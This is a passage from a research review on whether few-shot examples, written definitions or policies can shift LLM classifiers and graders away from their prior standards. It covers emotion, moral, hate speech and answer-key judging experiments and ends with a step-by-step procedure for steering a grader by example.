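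Instruction tuning may also affect the results. Gemma and OLMo, the smallest models in the 2024 emotion study, were untuned, while the LLaMA 2 models were tuned for chat. The group's studies of pooled labels, written explanations and copying used only tuned models. Since tuning also kept PaLM from overriding its priors, these studies might well miss a trend that depends on untuned models. McKenzie and colleagues also found that larger size hurt performance more in two tuned families when the task was to repeat a sentence with its errors intact.

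*Large Language Models Do Multi-Label Classification Differently* (Ma, Chochlakis and colleagues, 2025) provides a partial check because it tested Llama 3 models with and without tuning. The table shows how well the models' answers matched the human labels after ten examples, measured by micro-F1, which is F1 over all the labels counted together.

| Model | GoEmotions | Moral foundations | SemEval |
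|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, untuned | 0.28 | 0.12 | 0.52 |
| 70B, untuned | 0.36 | 0.23 | 0.60 |
| 8B, tuned | 0.43 | 0.29 | 0.54 |
| 70B, tuned | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.59 |

Tuning improved the match in five of six comparisons. The larger model did better on all three datasets without tuning, but slightly worse on GoEmotions when both models were tuned. This is weakly consistent with the idea that tuning reduces the benefit of size. But the study had no random-label condition for these scores, so they may reflect better priors instead of better use of the examples. The tuned 70B model also came from a slightly later version of Llama 3 than the others.

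### Several labels at once

The flipped-label tests asked for one label per text, while these datasets allow several. A language model writes its labels one after another, and Ma and colleagues found that it nearly always puts most of the probability on a single label at each step. This tendency is stronger in larger and tuned models. In 48% to 69% of cases on SemEval, the next label the model wrote was not the one that had been second most probable at the first step. A model could therefore give a label some probability and still leave it out.

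The same behaviour was even stronger on a factual task, tracking objects as they moved between boxes. It therefore comes from how models produce lists and does not require disputed labels.

Removing the list did not close the gap with human labels when Ma and colleagues asked about each label separately, so that the model only had to judge whether that label was reasonable. For the tuned 70B model, this raised the average F1 per text from 0.39 to 0.43 on GoEmotions but lowered it from 0.59 to 0.51 on moral foundations. Both scores were still below those of the BERT-based classifier, which scored 0.64 and 0.82.

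Other results from the same study suggest that the format matters somewhat. The classifier led by only 0.08 on two datasets with one label per text (hate speech and emotion in podcasts), compared with 0.25 and 0.23 on the two datasets with several labels. These datasets also differ in their texts and categories, so the larger gaps can't be attributed to the format alone.

Models quite readily learn from examples how often to give a text several labels. When more of the examples had several labels, a larger share of the answers did too. A change in the number of labels is therefore poor evidence that a model has learned which labels fit which texts.

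### Is there really a trend with size?

The 2024 emotion study included only one close comparison of model size, between LLaMA 2 13B and 70B. Gemma and OLMo came from different developers, and OpenAI has not published the size of GPT-3.5. The later studies mostly compared two sizes within each Llama family.

Those comparisons give mixed results. On annotator 01's use of "authority", the smaller Llama model gained more than the larger one in all four comparisons, but on the same person's use of "equality", the larger model did better in three of four. In the haystack experiments, larger models usually distinguished human from random labels more sharply than smaller ones in the same family, though the trend sometimes reversed for Llama 2.

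Casanova and colleagues provide an independent check on labels for toxic comments, counting how often a definition, examples or both corrected a model's zero-shot mistakes. Across nine tuned models, the rate was 34.8%. In the Llama 3.1 family, it fell from 37.5% with 8 billion weights to 31.3% with 70 billion. In the Mistral family, it rose from 31.6% with 7 billion to 44.2% with 24 billion, the highest of all. DeepSeek-V3, by far the largest model with 671 billion, came second with 38.1%.

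These rates aren't strictly comparable because each model made different mistakes. A strong model's mistakes may be only on the hardest comments or on mislabelled ones. Still, the results give little support to a general rule that larger models' answers are harder to change.

The problem also occurs in less value-laden tasks. On detecting irony and telling subjective sentences from objective ones, examples corrected 45.0% of the mistakes. Random guessing would have corrected about half, because both tasks have two possible answers.

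### Separating values from noise

Directly comparing emotion and moral foundations with topic or entailment can't isolate the effect of values, because the tasks differ in too many other ways. Emotion and moral labels are less consistent, and a text can have several of them. Most human labels also agree with the model's prior, so only a few examples give evidence of a different boundary between labels. Few-shot examples could also have less effect on a factual task with these features.

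Annotator 01's habit suggests a better experiment. Researchers could label a set of comments by a fixed rule, such as whether the comment mentions an authority figure. One prompt would ask whether the comment mentions an authority figure, and another would use the same comments and labels but ask whether it appeals to the moral value of authority. The mapping and the noise would be identical, so the prompts would differ only in whether the question is a moral one. Because the two questions would start from different priors, researchers would need to compare comments where the model's zero-shot prediction contradicts the rule under both questions.

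Researchers could then replace a growing share of the labels in both prompts with random ones. If the model falls back on its prior because labels are inconsistent, it should follow both sets well at first and then get worse on both. If moral content itself makes the prior harder to override, the model should follow the moral version less well even when every label is consistent. Running the test on tuned and untuned models of several sizes would show whether tuning causes any such added difficulty.

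## Can examples or written rules make a model apply a standard it does not favour?

The most direct test would flip the labels on moral judgements. The prompt would describe several actions, with the decent ones labelled "wrong" and the cruel ones "acceptable", and the model would then label a new action. ETHICS, a benchmark of short scenarios with moral labels, could supply the material. But no published study seems to have flipped those labels in a model's prompt or replaced them with neutral ones. The available evidence comes from related experiments, most of which used written rules rather than examples.

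### What the missing experiment would need

Krishna Kumar's hate speech prompts would be easy to adapt because they put the same instruction above both correct and flipped examples. A moral version could ask the model to classify an action as "acceptable" or "wrong". Researchers would run it with correct, random, flipped and neutral labels, alongside a factual task with the same number of labels and similar zero-shot accuracy.

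Flipping every label would still test only how the model uses the words. To test whether it can apply a different standard, researchers would have to move the boundary between right and wrong, for example by labelling every lie wrong, even a kind one about a bad haircut. They would then score the model only on the kind lies it had accepted before seeing any examples. For *Morality is Contextual*, Morlat, Nahon and colleagues (2025) asked 101 people to blame, support or stay neutral about actions in 300 scenarios involving killing, deception and lawbreaking. The scenarios that divided those people might make good contested items for such a test.

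The models must also be able to do the original task, which may be hard to arrange. Kim and Flanigan (2026), in *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, turned ETHICS scenarios into questions with two options, and nine models got only 50.3% of them right on average. GPT-4o answered 84.7% of the factual questions correctly but only 48.6% of the moral ones. Accuracy that close to chance would make the flip share meaningless. One would expect GPT-4o to do better than chance on questions about ordinary decency, so the question format may partly explain the low scores.

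The low scores also weaken the study's main conclusion. Kim and Flanigan told the models that experts, or most people, favoured a particular answer. On factual questions, the models corrected 40.2% of their wrong answers after a helpful hint and gave up 31.8% of their right answers after a misleading one. On moral questions, the two rates were 36.8% and 37.1%. Kim and Flanigan conclude that models can't tell good pressure from bad on moral questions. But if a model's answers match the benchmark only by chance, helpful and misleading hints differ only in whether the benchmark counts the suggested answer as right. Both contradict the model's own answer, so we would expect equal rates. This objection doesn't affect the more modest finding that misleading hints changed moral answers more often than factual ones in seven of the nine models. Hints are not examples, but this finding gives no sign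 that moral answers are unusually hard to shift.

The closest experiment with examples is in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*. The researchers asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct whether it would say various statements, after showing it up to 128 such questions with the answers a moral nihilist would give. Half of those answers were "yes" and half were "no", so the model could not match them by always giving the same one. The model needed fewer examples to adopt these answers than to adopt rotated sentiment labels.

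This is only weak evidence that a model's moral views are easier to override than the meaning of "positive". The researchers chose their personas partly because models learn them quickly, which biases the comparison, and "yes" and "no" kept their ordinary meanings throughout. A model that plays a nihilist in conversation also may not grade other people's conduct as a nihilist would.

### Policies that contradict the model's own answer

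*Ethical Reasoning over Moral Alignment* (Rao, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2023) tested written rules more directly, using four moral dilemmas and five OpenAI models. In one dilemma, Monica has done most of the work on a research paper, but her friend Aisha, who fell ill during the project, wants to be first author to improve her chances of admission to a PhD programme. Without further guidance, GPT-4 always answered that Monica should not agree. The researchers then added a policy that ranked one value above another, such as loyalty above impartiality, and told the model to decide strictly by that policy.

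Each dilemma came with nine such rankings and their nine reversals, so a model that ignored the policies and always gave its own answer would be right about half the time. A model's overall accuracy, *a*, can therefore be used to estimate how often it followed policies that opposed its usual answer. If it got every agreeing policy right, its accuracy on the opposing policies is 2*a* − 1. This is a minimum, because any mistakes on the agreeing policies would make the true figure higher.

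| Model | Accuracy | Opposing policies followed (minimum) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (davinci) | 53.2% | 6% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo (ChatGPT) | 68.1% | 36% |
| text-davinci-002 | 78.0% | 56% |
| text-davinci-003 | 83.1% | 66% |
| GPT-4 | 93.3% | 87% |

So by 2023 the best model usually did apply a ranking of values that contradicted its own answer, while GPT-3 almost never did.

Part of this success was reading comprehension. The most specific policies named the people and the values in conflict, for instance by putting loyalty to Aisha above the norms of scientific publishing, which nearly states the answer. The most abstract policies named only the values. On policies about consequences, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 100% with the most specific wording to 83.3% with the most abstract, and text-davinci-002's fell from 87.5% to 43.8%. The intended answers were also debatable. Five human annotators matched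 them on only 45 to 51 of the 72 combinations of dilemma and policy, so some of the model answers counted as errors may be reasonable readings.

All the models had trouble with the dilemma of Rajesh, who can get a home near his work only by deceiving neighbours whose cultural beliefs conflict with his diet. Even when the policy put compassion for those beliefs first, GPT-4 answered that he should take the home because he could keep eating meat and still respect his neighbours. Rao and colleagues see this as a bias towards individualism over community values. That would be a good example of a bias overriding a written rule, but the evidence comes from one dilemma.

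They also suggest that heavy alignment training made ChatGPT more rigid than text-davinci-003. But ChatGPT was a much cheaper model and may have differed in other ways, and GPT-4 did best even though it had alignment training too. None of the dilemmas required a model to apply a policy that most people would find repugnant, which might be a harder test.

Stating the ranking of values also means the model doesn't have to work it out. In *Reading the Room* (2026), agents had to identify a community's norms and follow them. The norms were simple, but performance varied a lot, even with a frontier-level model.

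### Examples of choices and examples of scores

In *Steerable Pluralism*, Adams, Hu and colleagues (2025) added examples to a written target, such as high care and low authority, and had a model pick the chatbot reply that came closest. The replies answered morally loaded questions from Reddit. Each question had at least two, which annotators had rated on six moral foundations. A second dataset has ratings for five ordinary qualities, such as correctness and verbosity, and provides a rough non-moral comparison.

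The table shows how often the models picked the right reply, first when given only the written target and then when also given five similar questions with their right answers.

| Ratings | Model | Target only | Target and examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral foundations | Llama-3.2-3B | 50.1% | 49.4% |
| Moral foundations | Mistral-7B | 54.1% | 53.7% |
| Ordinary qualities | Llama-3.2-3B | 51.1% | 48.5% |
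| Ordinary qualities | Mistral-7B | 51.4% | 51.7% |

Guessing between the two replies would be right half the time. The written targets barely helped these small models, and the examples added nothing. The examples failed just as badly on ordinary qualities, so moral content is unlikely to be the main obstacle. Five solved questions may give too little information about a target with up to six parts.

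Examples helped a little when Adams and colleagues used them differently, as a guide to scoring. They gave the model five scored examples and asked it to score every reply on each quality. A formula then picked the reply whose scores were closest to the target. On the moral data, averaged over all possible targets, the examples raised accuracy from 53.2% to 55.1% for Llama and from 55.8% to 56.2% for Mistral.

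This method also did better on targets the models did not favour. By default, the models preferred replies that rated highly on the moral foundations. When they chose replies directly, they struggled to follow a target of low ratings on every foundation, even though the prompt described it. With scoring, accuracy was similar for high and low targets. The formula chooses the reply, so the model only has to recognise that a reply shows little care.

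However, a formula applied to feature scores might give stricter judgments than the people whose standard it is meant to capture, given what Balagopalan's team found about reporting features and judging violations.

A larger model helped much more with ordinary qualities than with moral ones. Replacing Llama-3.2-3B with Llama-3.3-70B raised the scoring method's accuracy from 59.0% to 68.4% on ordinary qualities, but only from 58.1% to 58.9% on moral foundations. Moral standards may be harder to teach, but the moral ratings were also cruder, which limits how much better scoring can raise accuracy. They combined three crowd workers' annotations, and a reply was placed in the middle of the scale for any foundation the workers hadn't linked to it.

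### Do models use the definition or the label?

A model may ignore a written standard when the label is familiar. This matters to political scientists, who often define everyday words in special ways. In one codebook (a document that defines the categories for a research project), a "riot" is a clash between groups that don't include the police or army. A crowd that fights the police over a political event belongs under "violent political demonstration". Many people would call such a crowd a riot, so it is a natural contested item.

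In *Codebook LLMs*, Halterman and Keith (2024) asked Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B to use this codebook to classify news reports from Pakistan into its 12 categories. In one test they replaced the category names with neutral ones such as "LABEL_1". In another they shuffled the names, so that "riot" might appear above the definition of an assassination. The models did worse in both tests, which shows that they had relied on the names. The researchers also shortened the codebook step by step, and at one point Mistral improved when they removed the definitions and left only the names.

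Another test created contested items artificially. The researchers added a note to a category saying that it did not apply if the document discussed an elephant, and added a sentence about elephants to the document. The model was supposed to reject the category only when both were present. To pass, it had to answer correctly in all four combinations, with the note and the sentence each present or absent, and both models did badly. Whether a news report on political violence mentions elephants is not a moral question, so the models failed because they had trouble with exceptions in general, not because they disagreed with the standard.

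Training on examples worked much better than describing the categories. Fine-tuning Mistral on about 21,000 labelled reports raised its F1 score from 0.53 to 0.82. A few examples in a prompt provide far less evidence than those reports did. The category names also kept their usual definitions, so the result doesn't show that training would overcome swapped names.

### Hate speech under someone else's definition

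Two bachelor's theses from the same project at Delft University of Technology are closer to the moderator's problem. Both used small models and single datasets, so their results deserve only modest weight, but they made comparisons that are hard to find elsewhere.

Bateni (2026), in *Tailoring In-Context Learning Techniques for Definition-Based Hate Speech Detection*, compared prompts containing a definition, examples, or both on the same task. The test set was HateCheck, which contains 3,728 short sentences, mostly generated from templates. Prompts with examples included four hateful and four non-hateful sentences, chosen either at random or for their similarity to the sentence being classified. The table shows macro-F1 scores out of 100, using the definition written by HateCheck's creators.

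| Model | Neither | Definition only | Random examples only | Random examples and definition | Similar examples only | Similar examples and definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 75.0 | 82.5 | 77.8 | 78.5 | 87.7 | 84.1 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 83.1 | 83.1 | 83.8 | 82.8 | 91.2 | 91.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 80.2 | 80.0 | 84.0 | 82.9 | 94.3 | 93.3 |

The definition alone helped only Gemma. Adding it to a prompt that already had examples usually lowered the score slightly. Random examples raised scores slightly, while similar ones raised them by 8 to 14 points.

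The gain from similar examples probably overstates what the models learned. Bateni took the examples from the test set, where many sentences differ by only a word or two. For a sentence expressing hatred of women, the most similar hateful example was the same sentence with "despise" in place of "hate". A model could do well by copying the label of the nearest match, without learning HateCheck's standard for hate speech. Bateni also ran each set-up only once, so differences of a point or so mean little.

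HateCheck's labels follow the definition in the prompt, so the experiment did not deliberately set one standard against another. But the models seemed to have a wider concept of hate speech than HateCheck's, which covers only attacks on protected groups. Averaged over all 36 set-ups, they correctly labelled abuse of individuals "non-hateful" only 22.8% of the time, and abuse of unprotected groups, such as professions, 33.6% of the time. A definition or a few examples would need to change the model's answers on these sentences, but the thesis does not report separate scores for them under each kind of prompt.

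In *The Alignment of Large Language Models' Responses to Subjective Variations*, Bunovska (2026) changed the standard by relabelling an extended version of HateCheck six times, to match Bulgarian law, Croatian law, Meta's policy, Reddit's policy and two definitions built from an academic framework. Under her reading of the Bulgarian law, attacks based on gender or sexual orientation don't count as hate speech. Two models with about 3 billion weights classified the sentences with and without each definition, and saw no examples.

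Both models tended to flag too many sentences as hateful. The table shows the share of non-hateful sentences they wrongly flagged under each legal or platform standard, with and without the definition in the prompt.

| Standard | Flan-T5-XL | Qwen2.5-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Bulgarian law | 66% → 54% | 82% → 77% |
| Croatian law | 43% → 29% | 66% → 56% |
| Meta's policy | 43% → 32% | 66% → 70% |
| Reddit's policy | 54% → 39% | 74% → 68% |

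The definitions mostly improved the models' answers, but only slightly. They changed 5% to 10% of all answers, and F1 never rose by as much as 0.05. With the Bulgarian definition, 91% of Flan-T5's changed answers were corrections, yet the share of sentences it wrongly flagged fell by less than a fifth. Qwen's share fell by about 6%.

A model could also flag fewer sentences because being given any definition makes it more cautious, even if it ignores that definition's exceptions. Flan-T5 probably applied some of the exceptions, because under several definitions that left out gender or attacks on dominant groups, its corrections were especially common on sentences about those subjects. Qwen's corrections showed no such pattern.

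These results fit the view in *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (Neumann and Turk, 2026) that a policy in a prompt can't fully govern a model's behaviour. But they may understate what newer models can do. Qwen3-4B, which is only slightly larger, responded to most of the deleted rules in *LPG*. The texts and policies also differed, so the model may not explain the whole gap.

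Bunovska's relabelled sentences could also be used as examples, to test whether examples move a boundary further than a definition does. The examples would have to come from different templates than the test sentences, to rule out copying. *Case as Judge* (2026) describes a moderation system based on a similar principle, where changing the policy means updating the labels on past cases.

### A new case is not a new standard

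A model's moral judgements can change without any rule or example in the prompt. In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, Sauter and Schirmer (2026) rewrote 302 dilemmas in which one option breaks a moral rule, each in up to three ways. One version spelled out the benefit of breaking the rule, another described the victims' suffering vividly, and a third replaced strangers with people close to the decision-maker. Nearly all of the 22 models became more likely to break the rule, mostly by 5 to 15 percentage points. The average shifts were similar, at 8 to 12 points, among 132 people surveyed on 20 of the dilemmas.

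Sauter and Schirmer slightly changed the case being judged, so their result is not evidence that prompts can override a model's standard. Relabelled examples, by contrast, leave the case alone and try to replace the standard. If a model's standard already allows people to do more for their families than for strangers, its verdicts on the original and changed cases will differ even though the standard stays the same, just as a person can be willing to smuggle medicine for their own child but not for a stranger without changing their morals.

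The other two rewrites are less clear-cut. If a dilemma already implies that breaking the rule would save lives, saying so outright arguably leaves the case unchanged, and a shift looks more like sensitivity to wording. Even then, the model hasn't adopted a new standard, since the prompt didn't contain one. A shift of this size also needn't change the verdict, because a model that goes from a 10% to a 20% chance of breaking the rule will still usually obey it.

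Other irrelevant changes can reverse verdicts. *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?* (2026) reports that, in one part of ETHICS, inducing an emotion made models rate unreasonable claims above reasonable ones in 3% to 20% of scenario groups. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) describes a case in which DeepSeek changed its verdict from "safe" to "unsafe" when the researchers reworded a policy without changing its meaning.

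An experiment with flipped or redrawn moral labels would therefore need to control for this instability. Researchers could reword the prompt without changing the standard, count how many verdicts on contested items change, and attribute to the examples only the changes beyond that number.

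## What does this mean for steering a grader by example?

Overall agreement, the share of test items on which the grader's verdict matches the user's label, is the usual check of whether examples have made a grader apply the intended standard. It can rise while the grader still follows its prior on most of the items where the examples were meant to change its verdict.

### Two graders with the same score

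Suppose a moderator labels 500 comments, and her standard differs from the grader's prior on 50 of them. Without examples, the grader follows its prior on every comment, so it gets the other 450 right and scores 90%. After seeing her examples, it gets 20 of the 50 right but makes 9 new mistakes on the other 450. It now has 461 right answers, or 92.2%, which looks like a slight improvement in an already good grader. But it still follows its prior on 30 of the 50 comments where her standard differs, or 60%.

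Another grader could reach the same score in a very different way:

| Grader | Contested comments right (of 50) | Other comments right (of 450) | Overall agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 0 | 450 | 90.0% |
| A, with examples | 20 | 441 | 92.2% |
| B, with examples | 50 | 411 | 92.2% |

Grader B applies the new standard, but also to comments it shouldn't cover. The moderator would want to give grader A more evidence of the new standard and show grader B where that standard stops applying. She can't tell from the overall scores which problem she has.

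If a share *c* of the items is contested, and the grader gets a share *m* of those right and breaks a share *b* of the rest, then

overall agreement = (1 − *c*)(1 − *b*) + *cm*.

When *c* is 0.1, moving every contested item adds only 10 points, and a few new mistakes elsewhere can offset much of that gain. Reporting *m* and *b* separately is therefore better. Even then, 50 contested comments is a small sample, and a result of 20 out of 50 is compatible with a true rate from about 27% to 54%.

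Some test sets also leave out the items that matter most. In *UDHRBench* (2026), four models judge whether chatbot answers respect human rights, given short instructions, detailed instructions or four examples. The comparison covers 3,356 answers that people had labelled aligned or misaligned. The researchers analyse the "partially aligned" answers separately, and these probably include many on which reasonable standards differ.

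### Judges that overrule the answer key

Researchers can also create contested items. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) gave 13 LLM judges (models that grade other models' answers) a question, an answer key and a candidate answer to mark by the key. They then replaced the key with a false one. For example, if the key's answer for Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book* is Bing Russell, the judge should accept "Bing Russell" and reject "Shere Khan".

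On science questions with randomly chosen false keys, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8%. GPT-5 lost at most 2.8 points on any of the four datasets. The table separates the two kinds of contested item on the science questions. A judge that marked by its own knowledge instead of the key would score close to 0% in both columns.

| Judge | Accepted the answer that matched the false key | Rejected the true answer |
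|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.0% | 85.5% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 30.3% | 42.1% |
| Qwen3-30B | 14.7% | 83.9% |
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning version | 92.7% | 24.0% |
| Qwen3-30B, reasoning version | 94.4% | 74.6% |
| GPT-5 | 98.8% | 91.8% |

GPT-4o marked about 86% of both kinds of answer wrong, as if an answer had to agree with both the key and the model's own knowledge, so it was not guessing. The small reasoning model made the opposite mistake and accepted most answers that agreed with either. A user who saw only their averages, 49.8% for GPT-4o and 58.3% for the small model, would miss this difference.

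The judges' knowledge seems to cause the problem, because the gap almost disappeared when the researchers changed the key to match the judge's beliefs. The gap was also larger for facts that never change than for facts that change quickly, which fits the idea that stronger priors are harder to override. Larger models were not reliably better. None of these questions involves a value judgement, so a grader can fail to follow a user's standard for reasons unrelated to morality.

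Lee and colleagues also tested whether better prompts would narrow the gap between GPT-4o's accuracy with true keys and with false ones, using four datasets with two kinds of false key each. Telling GPT-4o to rely only on the key narrowed the gap in all eight comparisons, such as from 48.7 to 34.1 points on the science questions with random keys. Adding examples of false keys widened the gap in five comparisons and narrowed it in three, never by more than 5 points. Asking for step-by-step reasoning narrowed the gap when the false keys were plausible, but widened it to 66.2 points on the science questions with random keys.

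This is the closest thing to a direct test of choosing examples from contested items, and the result is discouraging. But it covers only one model, and the examples could only convey "follow the key", which was already in the instructions. A moderator's examples would also show where her boundary lies.

### More consistent, but by whose standard?

More examples might help, as they did with flipped labels. Song, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Can Many-Shot In-Context Learning Help LLMs as Evaluators?*, had GPT-4o rate another model's answers to school maths problems from 1 to 10. When GPT-4o rated the same answers twice without examples, nearly half of its ratings changed. They then added up to several hundred rated answers to the prompt, with the reasons for each rating. Two runs agreed more often with more examples, but the improvement stopped by 256. Examples without ratings made almost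 no difference.

The example ratings came from GPT-4o's own earlier runs, so they reflected its prior. The study therefore shows that examples can make a judge more consistent, but not that they can make it adopt someone else's standard. Such examples might make a judge harder to steer, because they add its prior to the prompt. The evidence that examples improved GPT-4o's explanations is also weak, because GPT-4o compared them itself. It preferred the ones it wrote after seeing many examples to those it wrote after seeing none.

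### Turning examples into principles

A user can also turn examples into written rules and give the judge those instead. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) automated this for pairs of chatbot replies where a person had picked the better one. A model generates principles that might explain each choice, such as "select the more polite output". The algorithm groups similar principles and keeps one from each group. It then tests how well each one reproduces the human choices and puts the best few into a list called a constitution.

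The researchers tested principles that contradict a judge's prior by reversing every human choice in a sample from AlpacaEval, a collection of such pairs. They extracted principles from 65 reversed pairs and tested the judge on 65 others, repeating this six times. The table shows the judge's agreement with the ordinary and reversed choices. The flip share compares the two results obtained with principles.

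| Judge | Ordinary choices: without → with principles | Reversed choices: without → with principles | Flip share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72.6% → 68.5% | 26.9% → 66.4% | 0.94 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 64.9% → 67.4% | 35.9% → 39.5% | 0.20 |

GPT-4o had little room to do better, because reversing every one of its usual answers would have given 72.3%. GPT-3.5-Turbo received the same principles, written by GPT-4o, and its results barely changed. Extracting a good set of rules is therefore not enough if the judge can't apply them. GPT-3.5-Turbo did follow principles contrary to its usual preferences when the pairs were artificial and the rules very plain, going from 0% to 84% agreement, but that test reused the pairs the principles came from.

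Checking the principles against the labels was essential. When Findeis and colleagues skipped the testing and filtering, GPT-4o agreed with the reversed choices only 40.8% of the time. A user who asks a model to summarise her examples as rules should therefore test each rule on her own labels before relying on it.

The result is limited evidence about boundaries. Because every choice was reversed, a few principles may have been enough to make the judge prefer worse replies in general, including on points that no principle mentions. The researchers suggest something similar. The results also varied between repeats, from 54% to 72%, and a larger test with 324 pairs in each half reached 61%. The researchers didn't compare the principles with the same pairs placed directly in the prompt, so the experiment can't show that rules work better than examples.

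A smaller experiment used real differences between people. Participants from one region had favoured a particular model's replies, and principles drawn from 30 of their choices raised GPT-4o's agreement with them from 58% to 77%. Principles drawn from another group lowered it to 50%. However, the researchers measured agreement on the same 30 choices, so the results don't show how well the principles would work on new ones.

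### Models that take the standard as an input

Some moderation models are designed to apply a different standard each time they are used. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents two open models that take a written policy and a text, reason about them and return a verdict. Users can change the policy by editing it, whereas an ordinary moderation classifier must be retrained because it learns from thousands of labelled texts without the policy behind the labels.

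OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports a test that applies several policies to each text and counts an answer as right only if every label is correct. The larger model scored 46.3%, compared with 32.5% for the general model it was built from and 43.2% for gpt-5-thinking. These scores look low partly because the test is strict; a model that was right about each of five policies 86% of the time, independently, would score only 47%. The gain of almost 14 points over the general model suggests that training a model to apply policies helps, but the report doesn't separate the texts on which a policy calls for a different label from the one the model would have given without it.

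Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025) designed *CoPE*'s training around such conflicts. They fine-tuned the 9-billion-weight Gemma 2 model to answer 1 or 0 for whether a text falls under a policy. For each kind of harm, they wrote a moderate policy and four stricter or looser versions. For some, they also changed the definitions slightly, such as by removing one group from the list of protected groups. The same text could then have opposite labels under different policies, so a model that relied on a fixed idea of hate speech would often be wrong. Symbol tuning follows similar reasoning, but it replaces the label words instead of changing the policy.

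The table shows F1 scores for hate speech on ETHOS and on the researchers' own test set, which used texts and policy versions they had kept out of training.

| Model | Standard | Own test set | ETHOS |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoPE | Written policy | 91% | 84% |
| GPT-4o | Written policy | 87% | 84% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Written policy | 73% | 74% |
| ShieldGemma-9B | Fixed categories | 80% | 82% |
| LlamaGuard3-8B | Fixed categories | 74% | 83% |

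On ETHOS, two models with fixed categories came within two points of CoPE, so a good score there is weak evidence that a model can follow an unusual policy. The gaps on the researchers' own test set are better evidence. But the policies in that set were variations on ones CoPE had seen, and the paper gives no separate score for texts whose label changes between policies. *LPG* did test such changes, and another model built to apply policies usually failed to change its label when the policy required it.

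CoPE's method also needs clear policies. Chakrabarti and colleagues require people who apply the same policy to agree with an F1 of at least 0.9, though the procedure they describe mainly compares a GPT-4-based tool's labels under two wordings of the policy. Many moral standards would fail this test until someone wrote them out in detail. CoPE did worst on harassment, with an F1 of 0.73, and the researchers could not tell whether the cause was inconsistent data or the subject itself.

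### A procedure for moving a boundary

No published study tests a complete method for teaching a grader a disputed standard by example. The steps below combine results from different tasks and models, so some have much better support than others.

1. Record the grader's zero-shot predictions several times. Comparing them with the user's labels identifies the contested items, but a single run can mislead. Suppose the moderator's grader gives its usual verdict 95% of the time. One run over her 500 comments would produce about 70 disagreements, of which only about 48 are really contested. On a second run, still without examples, about a third of the 70 would come out right by chance, and she might credit her examples with this improvement. Taking the most common verdict over several runs largely avoids the problem. Song and colleagues' ratings show that judges can be this unstable or worse,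 although a scale of ten leaves more room for variation than a yes or no. She should also record missing answers. In *UDHRBench*, a safety filter stopped one of the four judges from grading about 35% of the items.

2. Choose examples from the contested items. This step is inferred. Examples picked at random may include none of these. But the only close test, with false answer keys, found little benefit. It probably helps to pair each contested example with a similar one on the other side of the boundary. For instance, a moderator who allows attacks on politicians could show an insult about a minister's record, labelled "not hateful", next to an insult about the same minister's religion, labelled "hateful". Otherwise the grader may become like grader B and allow both.

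3. Keep the labels balanced and consistent. Balance matters especially here because contested items often lean one way. If the grader is too strict, every contested example will carry the label "not hateful". The evidence on balance is direct but comes from small models and simple tasks, where prompts with only one label made accuracy collapse. Adjusting the models' probabilities afterwards left a gap of 40 percentage points in Liu's experiments, so it is safer to balance the examples themselves. Consistency has weaker support, since the closer match with individual annotators that Chochlakis and colleagues found was only a correlation. *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026) also uses examples from the individual evaluator whose judgements it simulates. When several people must share a standard, they could agree on a written rule first and label by that.

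4. Try neutral labels together with a written definition. This combination is inferred too. A label such as "category A" removes the pull of the familiar word, and the definition supplies the missing meaning. *SafePyramid* (2026) uses a related idea to test moderation models, with policies built on fictional concepts so that the models can't fall back on what they already know about safety. However, neutral names made Halterman and Keith's models less accurate. Neutral labels may improve contested items and still harm clear ones, so the user should run both versions and compare *m* and *b*.

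5. Run a flipped-label check. Researchers have tested this method thoroughly as a measure of how far examples can move a model, but its use for diagnosing a grader is inferred. The user reverses the labels on clear cases, with at least 32 balanced examples if they fit, and calculates the flip share. If the grader moves neither on flipped labels nor on contested items, its prior is probably too strong for examples, or it can't learn mappings from them. A version with neutral labels would help tell these apart. If it follows flipped labels but not the new boundary, the examples probably don't show that boundary clearly enough, and better examples are worth trying before a different model.

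6. Score held-out contested items separately. The arithmetic above is reason enough for this step, and the results with false answer keys show how much an average can hide. The test items must not be near copies of the examples, or the grader could succeed by copying labels. Estimating *m* to within about 10 percentage points takes roughly 100 contested items. If one item in ten is contested, that means labelling about 1,000 at random. A user who knows where her standard is unusual can search for such items directly, but should then measure *b* on a random sample. *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (2025) describes a statistical test for which features of an item go with disagreement between people and judges, and that could reveal a pattern the user had missed.

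7. Fine-tune the grader if the contested items still don't move. Training has good support when there are plenty of labels. It greatly improved Halterman and Keith's classifier, and OpenAI reports that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still beat gpt-oss-safeguard. Lee and colleagues suggest training judges on conflicts between key and knowledge but did not try it. A few dozen examples may not be enough. When Findeis and colleagues fine-tuned a small preference model on the reversed choices, its agreement rose only from 35.4% to 38.5%, on the same data that took GPT-4o to 66.4% by way of principles. The small model had 400 million weights, so its size may explain part of that difference.

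Two options lie between prompting and full fine-tuning. Soft prompt tuning trains a short string of numbers that is placed before the prompt, without changing the model's weights. *Adapting LLM Judges to Observed Human Annotation Policy through Soft Prompt Tuning* (2026) applies this method to judges. *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* instead uses a statistical model and a limited number of human labels to correct a judge's scores afterwards. This kind of correction can fix a grader that is too strict in some recognisable way, but it can't recover a distinction that isn't reflected in the grader's scores or in the features the user measures.

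### When a stubborn grader is useful

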